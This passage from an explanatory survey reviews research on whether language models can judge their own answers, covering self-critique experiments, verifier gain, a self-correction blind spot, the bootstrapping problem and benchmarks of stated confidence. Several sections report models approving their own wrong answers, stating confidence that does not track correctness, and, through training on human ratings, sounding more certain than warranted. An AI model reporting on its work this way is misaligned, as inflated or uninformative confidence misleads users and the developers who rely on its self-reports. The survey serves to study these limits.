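The model chose the expected label for only 47 statements. Some of the expected labels are debatable. For example, the coherent counterpart of the liar sentence was "The previous sentence is false", which has no clear meaning when no sentence comes before it. Still, debatable labels can hardly explain why the model applied "paradox" to half of the plain contradictions.

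Lee also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states just before it answered. At the best layer, the classifier separated coherent statements from the rest with 79% accuracy, after correcting for the unequal sizes of the two groups. Classifiers based on length or wording alone reached at most 54%. The model therefore had some internal information about coherence that its answers didn't reflect well. But every coherent statement had been written as a control, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise some other feature of the controls.

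Incoherence is different from falsehood. "James Monroe was the third president" is false but describes something that could have happened, whereas nothing could be both a square and a circle. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a related study that compared several open models' internal states for commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences. A signal that marks a sentence as impossible would not help a model catch a factual error like the one about Monroe.

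### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. The sentence's truth depends only on the weather and the speaker's beliefs, so it isn't a liar sentence. It sounds absurd because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. A model that answers "James Monroe" and then reports a confidence of 2% is in a similar position, unless it offers the answer only as a guess.

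Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 11 open models and Claude Haiku 5.5. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and added one of three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted "but that's okay" most often, "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence) less often, and "but it isn't" least often. People rank the three in the same order.

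Rewording Moore's sentence generally didn't make the models more likely to accept it, but changing the situation did, so they weren't just reacting to a familiar phrase. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and comment on it, and Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense because reading a line aloud doesn't commit the reader to believing it. In this setting, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 points when they didn't. Acceptance of the ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

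The researchers then tested whether the models were working out what a speaker in Robin's position would say. They described 12 situations and asked what Robin would say in each. Separately, they gave the models a statement Robin had made and asked which of the situations Robin might be in. If a model's answers are consistent, the situations it picks for Moore's sentence should all be ones in which it predicted Robin might say that sentence.

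Many of the models' answers were inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has evidence that the gate is closed but still believes it isn't. Most of the models thought that Robin would say the gate was not closed, and ruled out Moore's sentence. Yet when given Moore's sentence and asked what might explain it, they accepted this same situation. When the models reasoned first, they accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning.

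Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the paradox instead of deriving the answer from the speaker's state of mind. The models' written reasoning supports this, since Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. The mismatch alone is weaker evidence, because someone who hears a strange sentence has to explain it somehow and may settle on an unlikely explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

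### Self-reference, difficulty or a learned habit

Models wrongly answer "inconsistent" mostly when a puzzle's statements refer to one another, so difficulty alone doesn't explain phantom paradoxes. Bae's models solved only 18% of the constraint twins, which is worse than picking one of the four answers at random, but their most common mistake was "underdetermined", not "inconsistent". They solved 39% of the ordinary constraint puzzles, which had never been circular, and answered "inconsistent" for only 7% of those that had a solution.

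Self-reference alone does not explain these errors well either, since grounded sentences that refer to themselves caused fewer of them. They still caused some, and when such a sentence was false, Gemma called it inconsistent in all eight cases.

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the models learned to treat circular statements as paradoxical. The logic of the puzzles also had some influence, since the models answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the circular puzzles that had no solution and for 43% of those that had at least one.

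Bae proposes a more specific explanation, that models follow the references from one statement to the next and treat a failure to reach an answer as a contradiction. Starting with any guess and repeatedly revising it, as in Gupta and Belnap's theory, solves 15 of the 56 main puzzles. The models called these 15 inconsistent only slightly less often than the others, which suggests that they don't use this method. But all 56 puzzles are circular and none is grounded, so the main test can't distinguish a model that tries to follow the references and fails from one that only recognises a circle.

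The source of the habit is also uncertain, though Lee suggests it may come from training examples in which "paradox" is a stock response to puzzling claims. One could test this by training a model on solvable circular puzzles and checking whether the errors disappear on new ones. If they did, the habit would be a practical limit that better training can remove.

Rewriting circular statements as constraints greatly reduces phantom paradoxes, but the models then solve fewer puzzles and recognise only 16% of those that really have no solution. Bae therefore recommends giving the constraints to a separate solver program, which provides an external check as long as the constraints match the original statements.

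## Experiments with self-critique and self-verification

Only experiments can show how well a model judges its own answers to ordinary questions, which do not involve liar sentences. Early experiments produced sharply different results, largely because some gave the model help it would not have in ordinary use.

### The early dispute over self-correction

*Self-Refine* reported in 2023 that having a model criticise and revise its own output improved its results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. GPT-4's revised chat replies won 74.6% of head-to-head comparisons with the originals. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4's score on school problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT got about a quarter of these problems wrong but gave the feedback "everything looks good" on 94% of all its solutions, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong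 ones.

Other researchers had reported that revision did improve reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced those gains to the answer key. In the earlier experiments, a program compared each answer with the key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right. The model could repair a wrong answer but had no chance to spoil a right one. Huang and colleagues ran the experiments with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of revision:

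| | First answer | Revised, with key | Revised, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The common-sense questions have only five options each, so access to the answer key can raise the score a lot by itself. A program that used the key to keep GPT-3.5's right answers, and guessed up to twice among the four remaining options for the rest, would score about 88% without any self-criticism.

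Huang and colleagues also found that some comparisons were unfair. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words, and the feedback prompt contained fuller instructions than the first prompt. When the researchers moved the full instructions into the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. Comparisons involving debate between several copies of a model had a similar problem, because debate uses many responses. When both methods used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on school arithmetic, while a majority vote scored 88.2%.

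*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on tasks where a short program can check any answer. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the dots of a network so that linked dots have different colours. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and either GPT-4 or the program judged whether each answer was right.

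| | One answer | GPT-4 as judge | Program as judge | Right answers that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

GPT-4 did badly as a judge mainly because it rejected correct answers and then replaced them with worse ones. Self-critique helped only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected few correct answers.

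Asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, with no feedback, and letting the program pick out a right answer worked about as well as telling GPT-4 what was wrong. Blocksworld was again an exception. Naming the first error in a plan raised the score to 87%, compared with 68% for repeated attempts, so accurate criticism can help.

### Verifier gain

GPT-4's verdicts on graph colouring were right 72% of the time, even though it rejected nearly every correct colouring. A verifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) propose *verifier gain*, which is the verifier's precision (the share of the answers it accepts that are right) minus the accuracy of the solver (the model that gave the answers).

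Suppose a solver answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The table compares three verifiers:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of right and 60% of wrong answers | 665 | 180 | 79% | 9 points |
| Accepts 95% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 665 | 60 | 92% | 22 points |
| Accepts everything | 700 | 300 | 70% | 0 points |

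A verifier that repeats all of the solver's errors belongs in the last row, because whatever led the solver to a wrong answer also leads the verifier to approve it. The gain is positive only if the verifier accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. This condition follows from arithmetic and holds for every verifier, however capable, but the sizes of the two shares differ from model to model.

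A system can use the verdicts to withhold every answer that the verifier rejects. With the verifier in the second row, it would answer 725 of the 1,000 questions and get 92% of those right. *VeriSimpl* (2026) describes a stricter system, which turns written descriptions of optimisation problems into mathematical form. The model has to answer a series of questions about simplified versions of the problem, and its answers must agree with those of a separate solver program. GPT-4o's solutions that passed every check were right more than 90% of the time on average, but only about 20–30% of solutions passed, and some of the rejected ones were correct. The check is also partly external, because it uses the solver program.

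The system can also have the solver try again until the verifier accepts an answer, instead of abstaining. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 pairings of solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per question, and found that verifier gain predicted the improvement well. But verifier gain can overstate the benefit. Suppose the solver is always right on 700 questions and always wrong on the other 300. Retrying those 300 only produces more wrong answers until the verifier accepts one, so accuracy stays at 70%, even with the verifier in the second row.

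### Thirty-seven models on nine benchmarks

Lu and colleagues applied the measure to 37 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks covered mathematics, logic, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and academic knowledge. Each verifier read a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about it, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". The solutions came from the verifier itself, from other models in the same family (such as a smaller Qwen3 model for a Qwen3 verifier), and from models in other families.

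Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when a model from a different family verified them. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely than weaker models to accept their own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from self-verification because they already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves few errors that they could catch in another pass. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Consistent with this explanation, the training that turned the basic Qwen3 models into reasoning models raised their accuracy by 35.4 points but reduced their gain from self-verification.

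A phrase like "let me check" doesn't prove that a model checked anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites analyses in which most such passages had little effect on the final answer. Strong models also gain less from checking their own solutions partly because they have fewer errors to catch. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, while many of the solutions a strong model judges from other families come from weaker solvers that make more errors. A strong model's remaining errors also tend to be on hard questions, where errors are difficult for anyone to spot.

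Lu and colleagues offer separate evidence that similarity between the solver and verifier itself makes verification less reliable. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. The researchers measured similarity by converting the text of each solution into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then comparing the lists.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) controls for more of the alternative explanations, using questions about medical images. It considers only wrong answers and adjusts statistically for how lenient each verifier is, how readily verifiers accept each model's errors, and which set of questions the errors come from. All six verifiers still accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors. They could have done so without recognising the answers as their own, because a gap in knowledge that causes an error can also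 keep the model from noticing it, and a preference for familiar wording could have the same effect.

Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, but checking who the third president was takes the same knowledge as answering the question. Lu and colleagues also list matrix multiplication as a task with no shortcut for checking, although Freivalds's random test can check a product of large matrices with less work than computing it.

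### Errors in text the model is still writing

In the 37-model study, a verifier received every solution, including its own, in a fresh prompt. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) instead examines errors in a reply that the model has not finished. For example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's reply, and the model then continues. The wording is identical in the two versions, and only the marker of who is speaking differs.

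Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If the rate falls from 60% to 21%, the blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot on school arithmetic was 97%. Missing knowledge can't explain the drop, because the same model corrects the same error when it comes from the user.

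Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart with reasoning training. However, every prompt in this test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Prompts to reconsider did make models abandon right answers in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

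Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for chat models normally write polished ones, and the typical example in these collections contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of text by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of text by reasoning models, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot. The training result is strong evidence that the blind spot is a practical limit, since a small change in training removed most of it.

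The effect is much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. In the remaining cases, the model may have lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it in both settings. So the 64.5% figure comes from a controlled test and is not an estimate of how often models overlook errors they could fix.

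In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to explain the blind spot mathematically. They treat an error as a disturbance that grows or shrinks at a rate ρ as the model writes. In their theory, the blind spot occurs when ρ is at least 1, and a word such as "Wait" removes it exactly when the word's strength is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But their proof derives the opposite condition, that the strength must be less than this threshold. The formula also fails when ρ is at least 1, because the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word with some effect would remove the blind spot completely. Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait", so the theory doesn't yet explain the experiments.

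### Whether revision repairs more than it spoils

A system that revises its answers can repair wrong ones and spoil right ones. If its first answers have accuracy a, and revision spoils a share s of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, the new accuracy is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured both shares for eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In this method, the model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then judges the result. If it finds a fault, it names the first wrong step. A program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

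Accuracy rose by 20–40% when an answer key determined which solutions needed correction. When the models decided this themselves, they changed 10.9% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 70% accuracy ends at about 64%, and revision helps only a model that starts below 36%. This may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B gained so much from a second look in Zhang's test. It initially solved only 17.4% of the arithmetic problems, so it had few right answers that revision could make wrong.

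Using nine verdicts instead of one didn't solve the problem. Even when it took nine negative verdicts to trigger a revision, the system spoiled 6.0% of the right answers and corrected 3.5% of the wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues noticed that most of the damage occurred when the loop ran out of rounds before the model approved a revised answer, or when the model rejected a solution but couldn't find a wrong step. Their final system returns to the first answer in those cases, and with this safeguard the models corrected more than they spoiled.

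The studies above did not use the strongest models of their time. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a frontier model from earlier in 2026 that newer models have since overtaken. One copy answered 198 graduate-level science questions, and another copy, set to reason for longer, criticised the answers. The model scored 92.8% without criticism. Criticising each answer as a whole lowered the score to 86.4%. Criticising the individual steps lowered it to 87.9% after one round but raised it to 94.9% after four.

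The final gain is about four questions in a single run, and Chen chose the number of rounds after seeing the scores, so the gain may be due to chance. The drop from criticizing whole answers is larger and resembles what Huang and colleagues saw in much older models.

Chen also reports that step-by-step criticism raised the score of GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller version, from 26.7% to 90.0% on 30 competition problems. But a majority vote over five attempts, without criticism, reached 88.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the 26.7% baseline. If each attempt were right 26.7% of the time, choosing a right answer whenever the five attempts included one would score at most 79% on average. The baseline probably came from a different set-up, so the size of the improvement is unreliable.

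### Training models to verify

If models judge their answers badly because nobody trained them to do it, training should help. *Learning to Self-Verify* tested this on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In each round of training, the model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program marked them against reference answers. The model then judged its own solutions and earned a reward for judging correctly. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that the model couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

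The table shows how accurately the models then judged solutions written by another model. The middle column is for models rewarded only for solving problems.

| | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The researchers conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model a better judge. Results from the smaller models support this, but the 7-billion-parameter model improved at judging almost as much when trained to solve problems as when trained to judge. More surprisingly, models rewarded only for judging became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text.

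The improved verdicts had only a modest practical effect. When the smallest model used its own verdicts to help choose among 32 solutions, it gained between 0 and 3.4 points over a plain majority vote, and the 3.4-point gain came from one question out of 30. The study covers only small models and mathematics.

In this study the training signal came from reference answers, an external check that the model needs only during training. Afterwards it judges without them. The researchers discarded every problem on which all eight solutions were wrong, because such problems teach the model little. But users most need warnings about the errors a model makes every time, and this method leaves many of those errors out of training.

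A model can learn to judge code by predicting its output without running it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) found that two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained to write programs and the other only to predict their output, did better together than one copy trained for both jobs. Using such predictions to choose among another model's programs worked only slightly worse than running the tests. A verifier can therefore be useful even if it starts as a copy of the same model as the solver, though training the two differently seems to help, at least when the models are small.

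Mathematical proofs are harder to grade than final answers, since a proof can reach a true conclusion by a faulty argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write proofs and to judge them. Its verifier is a language model, not a proof checker such as Lean. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the faults the verifier reports are real, because the verifier might otherwise invent them. Training rewards the proof-writing model for finding and fixing faults in its work before submitting it, and alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proofs.

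As the proofs became harder to judge, the developers obtained new labels by having the verifier do more computation instead of asking people. The resulting model's strong performance on competition mathematics is evidence that the method works. The method is also the most self-contained of these training methods. If the verifier consistently overlooks a certain kind of error, even over repeated checks, the automatic labels will mark proofs containing that error as correct and train the next verifier to overlook it too. Meta-verification gives little protection against this because it targets faults the verifier invents rather than errors it misses.

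### A gauge certified by its own readings

Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the *bootstrapping problem*. Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000. Roxanne drives a car with a fuel gauge that she has never tested. Each day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full". (She can see this.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right today.

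After ten days, she has marked all ten gauge readings correct without ever looking in the tank. She concludes that the gauge is reliable, but a gauge stuck at "full" would have given her the same record.

Vogel was arguing against *reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic* considers a version in which a belief is justified if it comes from a highly reliable process and the person has no reason to doubt it. If the gauge is in fact reliable, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and about what the gauge reads are both justified. She can then use simple logic and generalise from many cases to conclude that the gauge is reliable. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she can learn this without testing the gauge, which hardly anyone accepts.

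The trouble starts before Roxanne generalises. On the first day she already concludes that the gauge is right, and her only evidence is the gauge itself.

Another reply adds to reliabilism the condition that a method can justify a person's beliefs only after they have tested it against other methods. Roxanne would then need to check the gauge against a dipstick or a record of how much fuel she bought. This gives the right result for the gauge, but the other methods need testing too, and in the end a person can only check their methods against one another.

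A third reply accepts that people may trust some sources from the start. *Suppositional reasoning and perceptual justification* (2016) defends this view of perception against objections by James Van Cleve. It argues that if perception can justify beliefs without prior evidence of its reliability, people already have justification, independent of experience, for believing that perception is reliable. Bootstrapping then gives them no justification they lacked. Even if this reply works for perception, it helps little with a fuel gauge or a language model, because nobody has reason to trust either before seeing evidence.

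A verifier that accepts all of its own answers is in exactly the gauge's position. Its approval would have been the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so the approval is no evidence at all. Most self-verification is not as bad as that. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted. With a solver that is right 70% of the time, the odds start at 7 to 3:

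| Share accepted (right, wrong) | Odds multiplied by | Chance that an approved answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 20% | 4.75 | 92% |
| 95%, 60% | 1.6 | 79% |
| 100%, 100% | 1 | 70% |

When a verifier shares errors with the model that produced the answer, it accepts a larger proportion of wrong answers, which moves it towards the bottom row. This is bootstrapping to the extent that the verdict depends on the same mistake as the answer. The models in the 37-model study still rejected some of their own errors, so their verdicts carried some information.

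Using the verdicts to measure the model's reliability repeats Roxanne's mistake in full. The verifier in the middle row approves 845 of the solver's 1,000 answers, so a developer who took the approval rate as the accuracy would report 84.5% for a model that is right 70% of the time.

A model that runs its code to test it can still miss its own errors, because it may work out the expected result in the same mistaken way. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions by AI agents that wrote engineering simulations and tested them before submitting. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the calculation the agent used to check it shared an untested assumption or an error. Since the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often such tests mislead overall.

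A verifier from a different family makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, and its approval rate is still not a reliable measure of accuracy. Measuring reliability requires some answers whose correctness is known independently, though not many. If someone checks 200 approved answers by hand and finds that 79% are right, the true precision on questions of that kind is probably within about six percentage points of that figure.

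## Measurements of self-reported confidence

A verdict of "correct" doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or nearly guessing. A stated probability can distinguish these cases, but only if the model tends to give higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Researchers have three ways to obtain such a probability, which often give different results.

### Asking, reading and counting

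The simplest way to measure a model's self-reported confidence is to ask it for a number, but that number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express certainty without learning how reliable those expressions are. Models also show the human habit of using round numbers. On one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026), 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites evaluations in which the wording of the prompt had large effects and no method worked best everywhere.

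Researchers with access to token probabilities can instead read P(True), the probability that the model gives to "true" when shown its answer, or the probability of the answer itself. This avoids rounding but works badly after written reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the model will then give C a probability close to 1, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence but ran into this problem.

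The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If a model is asked who the third US president was and answers "Jefferson" seven times out of ten, its measured confidence in that answer is 70%. This method detects inconsistent answers, but it gives a high score to an error that the model repeats. A model that has wrongly learned that Monroe was the third president may answer "Monroe" all ten times, which gives a measured confidence of 100%.

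Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared all three methods on seven open models that judged whether students' science answers met a given criterion. The average calibration error was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for agreement among five attempts and 0.235 for token probability. The five attempts agreed unanimously 89.5% of the time, yet about a quarter of the grades were wrong. Since only about 11% of the votes were split, more than half of the wrong grades must have come from unanimous votes. (Errors coincide easily when the only possible verdicts are yes and no, so agreement may do better on open-ended questions.)

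Stated confidence was the best of the three but still of limited use to a teacher. A teacher who accepted errors in at most 10% of the automatic grades could have used the larger models' confidence to automate 31% of the grading on one set of questions and only 4% on another.

### From token probabilities to stated percentages

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to continue text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model assigned to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

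P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples, and was usually close to 50%. It was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained further on human feedback, which at first looked badly calibrated. Dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed the problem on three tests. The training seems to have exaggerated the differences between the options' scores without destroying the information in them. Rescaling can't help a model that states 95% confidence in everything, because its stated confidence doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

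In more recent work, researchers mostly ask models to state their confidence as a number. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

The researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, so that they could vary the difficulty without changing the subject. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within a set number of years, and US life tables gave the real probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average, but the real probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81%, but the real probability was 92%. Confidence that changes too little with difficulty produces both errors,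 even without a general tendency toward overconfidence. The stated confidence of reasoning models followed the real probability much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of particular words in well-known books, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

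The table lists the two best models, the volunteer, a small model with the volunteer's accuracy, and the five models that scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The last column is the Brier score of a base-rate forecaster, which states its overall accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
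| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The comparison with guessing makes some models look worse at judging their answers than they were. A guesser who is right 25% of the time and always states 25% scores 0.1875, while a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores a worse 0.24. Of the five models that scored worse than the guesser, only Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by always stating its own base rate. The comparison with the volunteer makes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview look better than it was, because it matched the volunteer's score largely by getting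 more questions right. Relative to the base rate, the volunteer's confidence was the most informative in the table.

With only 200 questions, small differences in score mean little. One wrong answer given with 100% confidence adds 0.005 to the score, which is more than the 0.002 difference between the volunteer and the best models. The researchers ran each model three times, but always on the same questions, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the scores would change with different questions. One volunteer also can't represent people in general.

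If a model guesses at random on the unknowable questions and states 25% confidence, those questions add about 0.047 to its overall Brier score, nearly half of the best total. The best models did state about 25%, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that these models guessed right far more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. A model that states 25% but is right 40% of the time scores 0.26 on these questions, worse than if it had guessed at random.

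These questions also make part of the test easy for a model that can only recognise the type of question. Nearly every model could do the calculations, so a confidence near 100% was safe for those, and 25% was sensible for the unknowable questions. Only 100 questions, the spatial and word ones, were a harder test of confidence.

### Three handwritten answers

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Brianne Lee, October 2026) reports much more discouraging results. Lee gave six models three short answers to an exam question about happiness, written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, cautious style, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets.

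The accuracy and confidence in the table come from prompts that did not identify the sources of the texts. The correlation between confidence and correctness also covers three variants of the prompt. It would be 1 if confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and 0 if it did not help separate them at all.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
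| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Claude Fable 5 was the only model that was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. Three models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. If a developer sent these three models' low-confidence answers to a person for review, correct answers would be more likely to be reviewed than wrong ones.

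A model's average confidence can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 64%, close to its 63% accuracy, but its confidence in individual answers did not indicate which were right.

Lee ran more than a thousand sessions, but all of them used the same three texts. The results are therefore precise for those texts but do not show how a model would behave on others. The texts were also unusual because the writers' styles suggested the wrong ages. Lee presents the work as a case study and warns against using its figures as general error rates. The three matches within a session also depend on one another, so weak correlations such as Fable's +0.12 are less certain than they look.

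### Why the results differ so much

ConfidenceBench and Lee's study both asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, though ConfidenceBench used a preview version. The model tied for the best score in ConfidenceBench but had a negative correlation in Lee's study.

The mix of questions explains part of the difference. Suppose a model answers 50 easy calculations correctly at 100% confidence, then guesses on 50 unknowable questions at 25% confidence and gets a quarter of them right. Its Brier score is 0.094, better than any model's on ConfidenceBench, and its confidence correlates with correctness at 0.77. But its confidence is the same for every question within a group, so it doesn't distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. Lee's test resembles a single group, because its three items were of the same kind and the models' confidence varied little between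 them.

The measures also assess different things. A correlation ignores the overall level of stated confidence, so Fable's correlation was no lower for stating 67% when it was right 94% of the time. The Brier score penalises that gap, but it also improves when a model simply answers more questions correctly. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs results for questions of the same kind, including how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

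### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors partly to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so always guessing maximizes its expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.

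They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points, which is positive only if p is above 75%.

Right-or-wrong marking explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they would call a guess 95% certain, because stated confidence doesn't affect the score. Human ratings may give models a reason to overstate their confidence. Mohsin and colleagues point out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on human ratings can score higher by sounding sure.

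### Reinforcement learning and confidence

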